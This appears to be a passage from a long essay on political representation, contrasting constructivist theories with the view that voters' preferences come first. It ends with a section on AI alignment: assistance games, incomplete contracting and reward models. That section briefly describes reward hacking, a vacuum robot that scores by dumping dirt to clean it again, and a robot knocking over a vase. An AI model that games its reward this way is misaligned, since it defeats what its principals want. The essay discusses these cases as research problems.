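Two women with the same income and the same number of children could now belong to different programmes because one husband had died and the other had left. The widow received a benefit her husband had earned. The other woman was a "welfare mother", and until 1968 some states could cut off her children's aid if officials found that a man spent nights at her home. Politicians later campaigned against welfare mothers as a group, as Ronald Reagan did in 1976 with stories about a woman in Chicago who cheated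 the system.

The women could use the category too. In the late 1960s the National Welfare Rights Organization recruited thousands of recipients, mostly Black mothers, who demonstrated for higher payments and fairer treatment. The organization had collapsed by 1975, well before Soss's interviews. So the same programme could produce activists or mostly discouraged clients, depending partly on whether anyone was organizing them.

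None of this shows that AFDC changed what recipients wanted for their families. A mother who thought it useless to complain about a late cheque still wanted the cheque. A defender of the priority assumption could say that the programme suppressed her demands without changing her preferences.

That would still be a serious problem for anyone who judges representation by responsiveness. Suppose 1,000 AFDC families and 1,000 disabled workers want higher benefits equally badly, but only 20 of the families write to their legislator, while 200 of the workers do. A legislator who gives every letter equal attention will treat all the letter writers fairly but spend ten times as much effort on the disabled workers. An opinion survey would reduce the bias because it reaches people who do not write. But it could not show what the families might have wanted if they had been used to thinking of themselves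 as citizens with a claim on the government.

### Two solutions that Disch rejects

One way to defend the standard picture is to ask what people would want if they were well informed. Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus, among others, developed statistical methods for estimating this. Suppose 70 percent of well-informed renters favour a housing bill, compared with 50 percent of otherwise similar but poorly informed renters. The researcher infers that about 70 percent of the second group would also favour the bill if they knew more, and treats that figure as the one a representative should match.

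For Disch, this only restores the priority assumption in a hypothetical form. These preferences are supposed to be a standard independent of politics, but well-informed people get much of their information from politicians and the press and, as Zaller's findings on Vietnam suggest, often adopt leaders' views too. The 70 percent might therefore reflect what attentive renters have heard as much as what renters really want.

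This objection seems right about the overall figure, but it applies less to simple corrections of fact. If someone opposes foreign aid because they think it takes a quarter of the federal budget, we can tell them it takes about one percent without deciding what their interests are.

The other solution is to distinguish representatives who educate their constituents from those who merely persuade or manipulate them. Mansbridge relied on this distinction for anticipatory representation, and *Constituency Deliberation* (2015) describes it as the way deliberative theorists try to avoid the constituency paradox. But people usually call a message educational when they think it has helped the audience see its interests more clearly. We would have to know those interests already to apply the distinction, and the problem arose because we couldn't identify them independently. A legislator's letter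 about pensions might look like education to their supporters and manipulation to everyone else.

Disch also dislikes the image of the classroom. She told Gentile Fusillo that expecting people to study politics before they take part in it does democracy a disservice. She follows the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that conflict draws people into politics. On this view, people often find out what they care about by taking sides.

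Yet Disch thinks some persuasion is illegitimate. Her example in the Democracy Paradox interview is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By her account, the American and British governments had already decided on war when they staged a search for weapons to make the decision look open. She considers this worse than an ordinary lie because they put on an elaborate show to win public support.

This fits fairly well with her refusal to separate education from persuasion, though the two positions may look inconsistent. We can establish that a government only pretended to investigate by looking at evidence of what it did, without a theory of its citizens' true interests. The same is true of the politician who spends 3 a term persuading voters to support a lobby's policy. If the politician hides the favour worth 4, he or she deceives voters about why they are hearing the argument, whether or not the policy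 is good for them.

Disch is less sure about other cases. In the Czech interview, she and her colleagues discuss the false claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 election. She thinks many people accept it because they identify with Trump, not because anybody offered them evidence, and says she is unsure whether "manipulation" is the right word. She also concedes that helping people understand what is going on around them is an important part of good representation.

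### Judging the whole system

Disch proposes to judge representation by what she calls the *reflexivity* of the political system as a whole. A system is reflexive to the extent that it keeps claims about people open to challenge and takes objections into account. A legislator's self-serving portrayal of a district may do little harm if opponents, journalists and the people themselves can readily dispute it, but it is more dangerous if nobody else has the means to reply.

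She adds a test for particular policies and institutions, taken from Schattschneider's idea of *bias*. Every way of organizing politics makes some conflicts easy to fight and keeps others out of sight, so we can ask which conflicts a policy opens and which it suppresses. In the 2012 article, Disch applies this test to economic inequality in the United States. Martin Gilens had found in 2005 that when rich and poor Americans disagreed about a policy, government decisions tended to follow the preferences of the rich. Disch thinks the deeper fault is a system that helps wealthy interests form and be heard, while making it harder for Americans who want less inequality to mobilize.

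Tax breaks are a good example of a suppressed conflict. Suzanne Mettler reported in 2010 that three in five people who had claimed the tax deduction for mortgage interest said they had never used a government social programme. The deduction costs the government a great deal and is worth most to people with large mortgages. Homeowners who do not recognize it as a benefit are unlikely to argue about who should get it, and so are renters, who do not receive it.

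Challenges that never happen are harder to count. AFDC recipients were legally free to complain, so a researcher who looked only at formal rights would have called the programme open. If recipients rarely complained, they might have been intimidated or satisfied. Deciding which seems to require some knowledge of what they had reason to complain about, and that would bring back the independent interests that Disch wants to do without.

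Soss's method suggests a partial answer. If similar people make more demands under one programme than under another, the difference is evidence that the second programme discourages demands, even if we don't know what those people's true interests are. Such a comparison can show that one arrangement is more open than another, but not how much openness is enough. It also requires a second programme.

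### The 2021 book and a critic

In *Making Constituencies*, Disch applies these ideas to American polarization. Political scientists call the separation of voters into two ideologically uniform parties *sorting*. Disch thinks politicians and institutions do much of the sorting themselves, while some explain it by a natural tribalism that politicians can only reflect. In the interview with Broučková and Bíba, she says candidates often take extreme positions to win party primaries, then tell voters that nothing matters more than defeating the other side. Voters who adopt the same attitude confirm this story. She recalls Barack Obama's 2004 Democratic convention speech as an attempt to tell a different story, in which the country was not simply divided into red and blue.

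If she is right, changing the voting system might change what voters seem to be like. Disch favours ranked-choice voting, which lets people name a second preference, and has a particular interest in *fusion*, which lets two parties nominate the same candidate. In North Carolina in the 1890s, Republicans and Populists used fusion to form a winning coalition of Black and white voters. That coalition is at least evidence that the existing division between the parties was not the only one available. (White supremacists destroyed it by fraud and violence within a few years, so it also shows how much resistance a new constituency can meet.)

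In a critical dialogue in *Perspectives on Politics*, a reviewer of *Making Constituencies* (2022) praised the book's attention to institutions but found it ambiguous, because representatives create constituencies in some passages and activate existing identities in others. If representation created everything, it would be hard to explain why some attempts to mobilize people fail. Michael Howard's 2005 campaign would be one example.

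The reviewer also objected that if voters have no preferences before they are represented, a representative has none to betray, and nothing seems to make one way of sorting voters better than another. Yet Disch plainly thinks that some ways are worse. She had faced the problem before, in a 2015 article whose title asked whether the constructivist turn was "a normative dead-end". Ballacci, in *Constructivist Representation and Democracy*, likewise speaks of a "normative deadlock", because constructivists seem to confirm the old elitist view that we cannot understand people's preferences apart from their leaders' manoeuvres.

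Disch answers both points most clearly in her conversation with Gentile Fusillo, though she was not replying to the reviewer there. On failed mobilization, she says that people who make representative claims seek a response and can meet resistance from the world. This is sensible, but it means that people's circumstances or earlier commitments limit how representatives can shape them. On values, she says that her belief in a broadly inclusive democracy is a commitment she makes as a person and political actor, not a theory. That commitment lets her ask which constituencies a system mobilizes and which it pushes aside, and condemn voter suppression without claiming to know how the excluded would have voted.

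Constructivism offers no argument for the commitment to someone who doesn't already share it. The standard picture offers none either, since no survey can establish that a government ought to do what its people want. The charge that constructivism leaves nothing to betray is also overstated. If a party persuades a woman to want a state pension and then abandons the scheme, it has let her down, even though the idea came from the party. Constructivists need only deny that keeping the promise would prove the pension was good for her.

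Disch has had to apply her view as a member of the Ann Arbor City Council since 2020. She told Gentile Fusillo that she often has to work "patiently but aggressively" against her constituents and their interests, for example by funding action on climate change. The residents she overrules can vote her out. She also counts people kept out of the city by high housing costs as a constituency in need of representation, although they have no vote there.

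## Replies in defence of prior preferences and the agency model (2001–2025)

Disch's example of leaded petrol also suggests a good reply on behalf of the standard picture. Parents in 1970 already wanted healthy children, but most did not know that lead from exhaust fumes was getting into children's blood. The campaigners who told them may only have shown them how to get what they already wanted, without creating any new wants.

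Economists routinely separate people's *ends*, such as health or a higher income, from their beliefs about which policies will achieve them. An opinion about a policy depends on both. The priority assumption can therefore be compatible with much of the evidence that politicians change policy opinions, so long as politicians change people's beliefs and not their ends.

### Informing a voter whose ends are fixed

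Suppose unleaded petrol would cost a mother an extra $30 a year, and she would pay an extra $200 a year for it if she were sure that leaded exhaust was harming her child. At first she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is. Unleaded petrol is then worth an extra $10 a year to her (0.05 × $200), so she opposes a law requiring it.

A politician then shows her a study that found more lead in the blood of children who live near busy roads. She judges that this finding is thirteen times as likely if exhaust harms children as if it does not. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, she should multiply her odds by thirteen, from 5:95 to 65:95, which is a chance of about 41 percent. Unleaded petrol is then worth about $81 to her. She now supports the law, although she values her child's health and her money exactly as before.

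If the politician votes for the law, the vote will match an opinion that the politician helped to produce. The match is still evidence that the mother is well served, provided the study was sound. But a fraudulent study would have changed her opinion just as much, so the fact that her ends stayed the same isn't enough to show that she is well served. Defenders of the match assumption have to revise it so that representation is good to the degree that it matches what people would choose given their own ends and accurate beliefs. This is the most defensible form of the informed-preference standard, which Disch rejects.

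Politicians can mislead constituents even with accurate statements. *Political Machinations* (Chipman 2016) describes an experiment by Christian Grose, Neil Malhotra and Robert Van Houweling, who in 2007 arranged for every US senator to receive one letter supporting immigration reform and another opposing it. The senators who replied were honest about how they had voted, but explained their votes differently to each side. A senator might mention an amendment allowing more green cards to one constituent, and an amendment paying for border security to the other. Such letters raised support among people who disagreed with the senator, and left some of them believing the senator had taken the opposite position.

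The reply is also consistent with Broockman and Butler's finding that legislators persuaded voters about as well without arguments as with them. If the mother trusts her legislator's judgment, the legislator's support for unleaded petrol is itself evidence, much like the study. Broockman told Chipman that he considers the finding good news, because representatives would bring no benefit if they only did what a majority wanted. But an endorsement is good evidence only if it depends on whether the policy is good for voters. If a politician endorses whatever a lobby pays for, the endorsement gives voters no such evidence, and those who trust it are mistaken.

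### When the popular policy is the wrong one

In 2001 Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published *Leadership and Pandering*, a model of an executive who has to choose between a popular policy and an unpopular one. The executive wants to be re-elected and has some evidence, which voters lack, about which policy would serve them better. Voters want whichever policy is better for them and a competent person in office. *Pandering* means choosing the popular policy while believing that it is the worse one.

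Pandering can help politicians stay in office because voters judge competence partly by whether a politician does what they expect a competent one to do. Suppose voters think there is a 70 percent chance that a tariff would serve them better than free trade. Half of all politicians are experts who always know which is better, and the other half rely on advisers who are right 80 percent of the time. If all politicians act on their information, experts will choose the tariff 70 percent of the time and non-experts 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 percent of the time. A voter who sees the incumbent choose the tariff will put the chance that the incumbent is an expert at 0.70/(0.70 + 0.62), or 53 percent. If the incumbent chooses free trade, that chance is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.38), or 44 percent. If the challenger has an even chance of being an expert, voters will re-elect only an incumbent who chose the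 tariff.

Now take a non-expert whose advisers recommend free trade. Given what everyone believed beforehand, there is a 63 percent chance that the advisers are right. Let *r* be the probability that voters learn the truth before the election. A politician who follows the advice survives only if voters learn the truth and it vindicates free trade, which has probability 0.63*r*. One who ignores the advice survives unless that happens, with probability 1 − 0.63*r*. Someone who cares only about staying in office will therefore pander unless *r* is above about 0.79. (Once voters expect this, they will start to see free trade as a sign of expertise, so not every non-expert can gain by pandering.)

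Shotts told Chipman that newly elected leaders have less reason to pander, because voters have time to see how a policy turns out. The temptation is greatest shortly before a close election, while politicians who are far ahead or far behind can more easily make an unpopular choice. Newswise reports that a 2004 study by Canes-Wrone and Shotts found that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. The laboratory evidence is less favourable. In Woon's (2014) experiment, subjects playing voters created the incentive to pander, but those playing politicians did not take advantage of it.

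These models leave the priority assumption intact but weaken the match assumption as researchers usually test it. In the example, the politician who panders agrees with public opinion but serves voters badly, while the one who follows good advice goes against public opinion and serves them well. Economists can thus agree with Disch that a match between policy and opinion is poor evidence of good representation, without accepting any of her claims about how preferences form. The models also weaken the authority assumption, since the threat of removal makes the politician ignore good advice. Woon notes that under the right conditions it may be better to remove accountability entirely.

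### Changes that information does not explain

Some changes of mind are hard to describe as learning. A man might join a trade union for the cheap insurance and, after a long strike, come to care what happens to workers he has never met. He will have learned many facts about them, but he could have learned those facts without coming to care.

An economist might answer that the worker always wanted comradeship or self-respect, and discovered that the union provided it. George Stigler and Gary Becker defended this strategy in 1977, when they proposed explaining apparent changes of taste without supposing that tastes change. One can always find an end general enough to have stayed the same. But a representative who knows only that constituents want self-respect knows almost nothing about how to vote on a strike bill. If the priority assumption is true only of ends this general, constituents'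 prior preferences are mostly too vague to compare with a representative's votes, as the match assumption requires.

Campaigns may also change how much an issue matters to people. Suppose a voter scores one party 8 out of 10 on taxes and 3 on immigration, and its rival 5 on taxes and 7 on immigration. If taxes make up 70 percent of the decision, the first party wins by 6.5 to 5.6. If immigration makes up 70 percent, the rival wins by 6.4 to 4.5, although the voter's opinion of both parties on each issue is the same. A defender could say, sometimes correctly, that the voter learned how serious immigration was. That explanation is less plausible if the only change was that television mentioned immigration every night. However, Lenz found little sign that campaigns change votes in this way, so constructivists should not rely heavily on this argument.

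Group identity is the hardest case. A tenant can learn from information that a rent law would help other tenants, but not whether to think of them as "us". *Constructivist accounts of representation, in science and politics* (Hicks, 2023) gives the example of "MAGA Republicans", who did not exist as a group until after Donald Trump presented himself as their representative in 2015. Before then, a survey could have included the people who later joined the group, but it could not have measured what MAGA Republicans wanted.

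Hicks suggests a way to keep some of the factual check even here. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey's account of inquiry, he treats a representative claim as a hypothesis that certain dissatisfied people form a group, that a particular policy is harming them, and that a different policy would help. He reconstructs Trump's 2016 campaign as claiming that undocumented immigration caused rural poverty and that restrictions would cure it. The claim succeeded in the sense that many people accepted it, but Hicks thinks it probably fails as a diagnosis, because farm consolidation and the departure of young people are more likely causes. The test is useful for claims that promise a remedy, but less so if people supported Trump because they wanted recognition or a different sort of country. Dewey's approach also allows people to resolve a problem by changing their goals.

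### Fossen on acting for people and portraying them

A defender of the standard picture can also argue that constructivists have confused two meanings of "represent". Fossen illustrates them with a trial. "The lawyer represents her client" describes a relation between two people in which one acts for the other. "The lawyer represents her client as an innocent bystander" adds a third element, the description she gives of him. Either kind of representation can occur without the other. A lawyer silently listening to a witness is still acting for her client, and a journalist may describe him without acting for him.

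Fossen thinks Saward's five-part scheme has no proper place for the description of the represented, so he adds one, which he calls the *characterization*. Suppose the spokesman for a pensioners' association says he speaks for the elderly, that they have earned a comfortable retirement, and so the government should leave the retirement age alone. A critic might deny that he speaks for them, or accept that he does but dispute his picture of them, or accept both and still oppose the policy. Saward's single term "representative claim" makes these disagreements harder to tell apart.

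The distinction also helps explain how people can exist before they are represented and still be partly formed by being represented. Fossen imagines an insecure king who gains confidence from a portrait that shows him as majestic, and so becomes majestic. The king had to exist before anyone could paint him, but his majesty came from the painting. Residents who come to see themselves as commuters after hearing a candidate are in much the same position.

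This gives Fossen a better answer than Saward's to Thompson's complaint about the referent. People who offer rival portrayals must be talking about the same thing to disagree, but this does not require access to a reality behind all descriptions. Literary critics, for example, argue about Sancho Panza, who exists only in *Don Quixote*.

Founding a nation is a harder case, because the "people" in whose name the Declaration of Independence spoke did not yet exist as a people. Fossen argues that the Declaration referred to whoever would later recognize themselves in it. Someone could reject membership by saying "I'm not one of you", or accept it and object that "that's not who we are". A survey that asked only whether people approved of the Declaration would not distinguish these two objections.

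Fossen then uses the distinction to defend Pitkin's requirement that a representative be responsive to the represented. Disch takes this to mean that influence should run only from constituents to their representative. Fossen reads it as a requirement about justification, under which representatives must justify what they do in terms of their constituents' interests, but constituents need not justify themselves in terms of the representative's. This allows influence to run in both directions. The representative must also treat their own view of their constituents' interests as fallible and leave it open to challenge.

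On this account, the legislators who wrote to constituents about pensions did nothing wrong by persuading them, if they believed the scheme would benefit them and were willing to hear objections. A politician who promotes a policy in return for a lobby's favour fails the test even if everyone comes to agree with the policy, because the politician is acting for the lobby.

Fossen keeps part of the agency model. His representatives must act on the principal's behalf, as Fearon's agents do, but responsiveness, as he understands it, does not depend on reward or punishment. He does not defend the match assumption, and says he has no interest in reviving the view that good representation consists in agreement between politicians and voters. He shows that the people represented can precede their representation, but not that their wants do.

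Fossen argues that his version of responsiveness, unlike Disch's reflexivity, can explain why a system that encourages objections is *more representative* than one that encourages people to keep quiet. He says objections matter because representatives should serve other people's interests and may be wrong about those interests.

A constructivist could answer that appealing to interests adds little if nobody has final authority over what they are. In practice, Fossen and Disch would both ask whether people can object and whether anyone takes notice. Fossen himself says his notion gives no criterion for deciding who appropriately represents whom. A sincere legislator who has shaped a district's idea of its interests for twenty years will find it easy to justify decisions in those terms. Still, Fossen can explain better than Disch why the politician with the hidden favour has wronged the voters.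 Disch's appeal to openness explains what is wrong with hiding the favour, but Fossen's account also explains what is wrong with acting on it.

### Looking for a standard without a fixed will

By the late 2010s, many theorists sympathetic to constructivism worried that it offered no way to tell good representation from bad. Fabio Wolkenstein's *Revisiting the constructivist turn in political representation* (2021) reviewed two collections of their work and discussed how they handled such normative questions and how they tended to expand the possibilities of representation as far as possible. The two issues are connected, because a standard that works for members of parliament may be useless for judging pop stars and protest movements.

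Nadia Urbinati, an Italian political theorist, looked for the standard in democratic procedures. Bíba (2024), in *Powers of Will and Opinion*, explains her view that citizens have two powers, which should remain separate but in constant communication. Through *will*, they choose those who make binding decisions, and through *opinion*, they judge and criticize them. Both rest on equal political freedom. Bíba thinks this view can answer the charge that constructivists cannot recognize manipulation. On this view, manipulation undermines citizens' ability to question their representatives, so we can recognize it without knowing what they would have wanted if left alone. For example, a government that closes newspapers undermines that ability, whatever its citizens thought beforehand.

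Samuel Hayat, a French political theorist, thought Urbinati conceded too much to elections. In *Representation as Proposition* (Hayat 2019), he treats winning an election as one sophisticated way of making a representative claim, and says this claim needs democratic assessment like any other. He contrasts three ideas of representation. In *composition*, a procedure such as an election draws a representative body from an existing people, much as in the standard picture. In *imposition*, which he finds in Hobbes and Bourdieu, representatives give a group its identity and the members simply receive it. In *proposition*, representatives offer people an identity that they can then test, alter or refuse.

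Hayat's example of proposition comes from the French revolution of 1848, when the provisional government created an assembly of Parisian workers, known as the Luxembourg Commission. The government hoped that workers would peacefully discuss reforms there and stay off the streets, but the workers used the official identity it had given them for their own purposes. At the first session the delegates refused to sit until the government met their demands, and so obtained what Hayat calls the first social legislation in modern France. They later settled workplace disputes and promoted workers' associations. After the commission closed, former delegates helped to build an independent labour movement.

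The example is good evidence against imposition, but less clearly against the priority assumption. According to Hayat, organized workers had been asking for a unified official voice since 1830, and the delegates drew on the traditions of their trades and earlier plans for workers' associations. The commission may have changed what they thought possible more than what they wanted.

Hayat proposes *inclusiveness* as the democratic standard, meaning the ability of the represented to act politically and to challenge claims made about them. He thinks acceptance is not enough, because people may accept a claim under pressure, and agreement within a group may hide that its weaker members have no voice. He cites bell hooks, who argued that early American feminists had treated white women's experience as the experience of all American women. He says that undisputed agreement between representatives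 and represented should make us doubt that the relationship is democratic.

That goes too far as a general rule. The residents of a small town may agree with their councillor about the library because they have thought about it and the councillor is right. Hayat and Disch both need a way to tell contented people from intimidated ones, and comparisons like Soss's would help them.

Claudia Landwehr and Armin Schäfer, two German political scientists, try to keep responsiveness instead. They accept that voters' policy preferences depend on political argument, and that politicians do nothing for voters' autonomy by responding to preferences they have manufactured themselves. But in *The Promise of Representative Democracy* (Landwehr and Schäfer 2023), they argue that people bring concerns to politics from the rest of their lives, then work out through discussion which policies would address them.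 A mother whose welfare cheque is late knows she has a problem without a politician telling her, though she may need help deciding whether to blame the caseworker, the budget or the law.

They call their standard *deliberative responsiveness*, which requires that citizens and representatives form their preferences in inclusive and equal discussion, that policy respond to the results, and that representatives explain their decisions with adequate reasons. Elections, a lively public sphere and direct contact between voters and politicians contribute to this. Discussion among politicians alone is not enough. Landwehr and Schäfer observe that Germany scores highly on one international measure of deliberation, although many Germans feel that politicians make decisions behind closed doors.

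They also use a paradox named after the party researcher Moisei Ostrogorski to show that an election can produce a poor match with voters' preferences even if every preference is fixed. Suppose parties X and Y disagree on three issues, and each voter supports the party they agree with on more of them.

| Voters | Share of electorate | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Party they vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
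| Group 1 | 20% | X | Y | Y | Y |
| Group 2 | 20% | Y | X | Y | Y |
| Group 3 | 20% | Y | Y | X | Y |
| Group 4 | 40% | X | X | X | X |

In Landwehr and Schäfer's example, party Y wins with 60 percent of the vote, although on each issue 60 percent of voters agree with party X. Winning an election therefore does not show that a party's policies match what voters want, and the mismatch has nothing to do with persuasion. Landwehr and Schäfer conclude that public pressure has to continue between elections, so that party Y must either follow the majority on each issue or give good reasons for refusing.

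Their defence saves a reasonable version of the priority assumption, in which concerns come first and policy preferences develop later. But it relies partly on citizens seeing many of their concerns as pre-political, and they could be wrong about that. For example, a man who has always thought of himself as a taxpayer may not remember who first encouraged him to do so. The standard also has the same problem as Saward's acceptance test, because somebody has to judge whether the discussion was inclusive and equal enough.

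### Who gets to make claims

Inequality is a problem for all of these standards, because people can reject only the claims that somebody makes. Mark Devenney (2019) argues in *The Improper Politics of Representation* that constructivists have not adequately explained how inequality, especially in property, structures representation. According to Hicks, Urbinati similarly objects that constructivists neglect differences in who makes claims and whose claims others take up.

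Suppose each of the town's 60 homeowners gives $20 a year to a residents' association, and each of its 40 renters gives $2 to a tenants' group. The association has $1,200 to spend on leaflets and meetings, and the tenants' group has $80. Everyone is free to speak and to reject what they hear, but if money buys attention at the same rate for both groups, people will hear fifteen times as much from the association. After some years, even the renters may think that the town's main problem is property tax.

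Better information might not be enough to correct this. Mihai (2022), in *Foundational Moments, Representative Claims and the Ecology of Social Ignorance*, describes ignorance as something people maintain together, not merely a lack of knowledge. She thinks this creates a problem for constructivist accounts of legitimacy, especially when a new political order is being founded. For example, citizens of a new democracy might gladly accept a leader who tells them they all resisted the dictatorship, because this spares them discussing who collaborated. The economists' reply does not fit such people well, because they have not missed the relevant facts by accident.

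One advantage of the standard picture is that researchers who take survey answers as preferences can compare what rich and poor people want with what governments do, as Gilens did. A constructivist who distrusts those answers has a harder time saying what the poor are being denied. Hayat concedes something like this in a note, writing that research on agreement between voters and representatives rests on false assumptions but has acceptable normative implications. The comparison probably understates the inequality, because it leaves out demands that nobody has organized, but a measure that is wrong in a known direction is often better than none.

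### Wolkenstein and Wratil turn the theory into measurements

In *Political Representation as Communicative Practice*, Wolkenstein and Wratil (2025) try to make constructivist ideas usable in quantitative research. They define political representation as a relationship that arises when citizens positively evaluate what politicians communicate in their official roles. A vote is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A president may represent people who voted for an opponent, and someone who votes for a party out of habit, with no interest in its candidates or policies, has no such relationship with the politician they elect.

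Wolkenstein and Wratil hold that citizens and politicians influence each other, a position they call *interactive constructivism*. It keeps the voter's judgment central but doesn't assume that voters' preferences are fixed. Researchers have mostly measured whether politicians share voters' policy views and whether they resemble voters in traits such as sex, race or class. Wolkenstein and Wratil's six-dimensional framework also covers how politicians justify their decisions and how far they present themselves as independent of their party. They ask what voters want on each dimension as well as what politicians offer. Their case study examines how British MPs represented women during the 2019 general election campaign.

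They motivate the project with the puzzle that surveys of how citizens rate their politicians show no general decline, even though many scholars say representation in Western democracies is in crisis. These scholars blame politicians for manipulating opinion or losing touch with voters.

| Survey question | Period | Countries where ratings rose | Countries where ratings fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in politicians (European Social Survey) | 2002–2020 | Czech Republic, Estonia, Norway, Switzerland | Cyprus, Spain |
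| Whether MPs try to keep their promises (International Social Survey Programme) | 1996–2016 | Hungary, New Zealand, Sweden, Switzerland | Spain, Denmark |

The table lists only some of the countries surveyed. Trust hardly changed in several others, including Britain, France and the Netherlands. Wolkenstein and Wratil suggest that politicians may be making up for weaker agreement on policy by, for instance, explaining their decisions more convincingly. This hypothesis is sensible, and it can't be tested by studying policy agreement alone.

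Ratings may also have stayed steady because politicians have become better at winning approval through crafted talk, in which case the ratings would be a symptom of the problem rather than evidence against it. Wolkenstein and Wratil defend relying on citizens' evaluations because, they argue, what ordinary people value deserves provisional respect. That seems a good reason to measure approval, but a weaker reason to treat it as the basis of legitimacy. Ferejohn could rely on voters' approval because he assumed that what they wanted was fixed. Wolkenstein and Wratil allow politicians to change it, so researchers using their framework would also need to find out how each politician won approval. They could randomize the explanations that politicians give, as Broockman and Butler did with letters, and then see whether voters still approve after hearing from an opponent.

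## Users and the public as principals in AI alignment (2016–2026)

While political theorists were arguing over whether voters' wants exist before anyone represents them, computer scientists at Berkeley defined AI alignment in a way that assumed a user's wants already exist. They were trying to solve a practical problem in *reinforcement learning*, in which a machine learns by trial and error to get the highest total it can under a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. Designers easily choose the wrong rule. A vacuum robot that gets points for cleaning up dirt can score highest by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. The Berkeley researchers wanted a machine that would pursue the reward function of the person it was helping, which it would have to learn.

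### A game in which only the human knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe alignment as a game between a "human or principal" and a "robot or agent". Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*. Both players get the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their actions, and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. θ is drawn at random before the first move, and only the human observes it. The robot therefore starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as the human acts.

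In one of their examples, each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips, and the robot starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then infer a much stronger preference than the human has and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that the human has almost no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better overall by giving up 0.04 to teach the robot.

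The robot's estimate of θ can change at every step, but θ itself can't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as "static", and although their game has a rule for how the players' actions change the world, it has none by which those actions change θ. Not knowing what someone wants is a different problem from being able to change it. A doctor who doesn't know a patient's blood group can run a test, and the test will not alter the blood group. A doctor who asks whether the patient wants an operation may well affect the answer by how she asks. The assistance game treats wants like blood groups, much as Miller and Stokes drew no arrow pointing to the constituency's attitude. (Other researchers have since built models in which the machine can change what the person wants.)

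The game allows a person's wants to vary, because the reward depends on the state of the world as well as on θ. The same θ can describe someone who wants coffee in the morning and none at night. One could even count the person's current tastes as part of that state, but θ would then have to specify in advance how good it is to be a person with each possible set of tastes. This is Stigler and Becker's strategy of finding an end general enough to stay the same, and people probably could not observe such a θ in themselves.

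Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game in which the human knows what they want. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human is a "full information agent" to make the game much quicker to solve. Its method also drops the assumption that the human acts rationally, so the human can choose badly but must still know what they want. Many of Converse's respondents would not meet this condition on most policy questions.

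So the assistance game contains the priority assumption in a very strict form, and the match assumption holds by design, since the robot's reward is the human's. Authority plays almost no part, and an order from the human matters only as evidence about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that agents in economics are people with their own desires, so the principal has to give them incentives. A machine starts with no such desires, and they therefore attribute misalignment entirely to what the principal knows and the agent doesn't. The human doesn't need to threaten the robot with dismissal, just as Mansbridge's voters rarely need to threaten a representative who already agrees with them.

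### Contracts with gaps

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield (2018) drew on contract law to address rewards that nobody can specify properly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* starts from the *complete contingent contract*, an ideal agreement that fixes what an agent earns for every action in every possible circumstance. Real contracts have gaps. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 probably doesn't mention hurricanes, though neither side would expect a delivery if one destroyed the crop.

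Economists give several reasons for gaps in contracts. People cannot foresee everything, thinking and drafting take effort, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels to most of these reasons in reward design, and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the analogy to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A complete contract for such a model would need a correct reward for every possible answer to every possible input.

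Economists who study contracts also warn against rewarding whatever is easiest to measure. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to teach to the test, and may do better to pay a fixed salary. Similarly, the designer of a self-driving car can reward speed much more easily than consideration for other drivers, so may have to reward speed less than would otherwise make sense.

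Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the more important lesson comes from law. Suppose a robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room, and someone then leaves a vase in its path. The robot will knock the vase over, because its reward function includes no penalty for doing so. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention vases will still walk around it, because courts, employers, custom and the mover's own sense of shame supply an *implied term* that movers should not break things. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need outside norms of this kind. The machine would need to be able to work out what the community's norms require in each case, rather than rely on a fixed list, because the vase might be sacred, or the boxes might contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

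This analogy mostly keeps the priority assumption. The article's reasons for gaps do not include a principal who has not yet formed a want, and it attributes renegotiation to new information, not to a change in what anyone values. But implied terms weaken the match assumption, because some of them don't come from the principal. A mover must avoid the neighbour's vase even if the customer would be happy to see it broken. The article also describes misalignment in two ways that can conflict, as a departure from what people "actually value" and as a departure from their "true welfare". A machine that brings a smoker cigarettes might meet the first standard and fail the second.

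Authority has a larger role in the article than in the assistance game. The article borrows a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, the capacity to get one's choice carried out. A manager who can't read code but may reject any line of a program that an AI system wrote has formal authority and very little real authority. Teaching the manager to read code could have a drawback, because in Aghion and Tirole's model an agent has less reason to find things out if a well-informed principal is likely to overrule it.

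### Scores from comparisons

People who could not write a reward function can often say which of two results they prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained machines on such judgments. They showed raters pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game. Raters chose the better clip, called the two equal, or said they could not be compared, in which case the researchers left the pair out. The researchers used these choices to fit a *reward model*, a second program that predicts which clip a person would prefer. They trained the machine to raise the predicted score while raters continued to judge new clips. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, although it was unclear how to write a reward function for one.

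Developers use the same method to train chatbots, with pairs of written answers in place of clips. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and developers fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B comes as close as possible to

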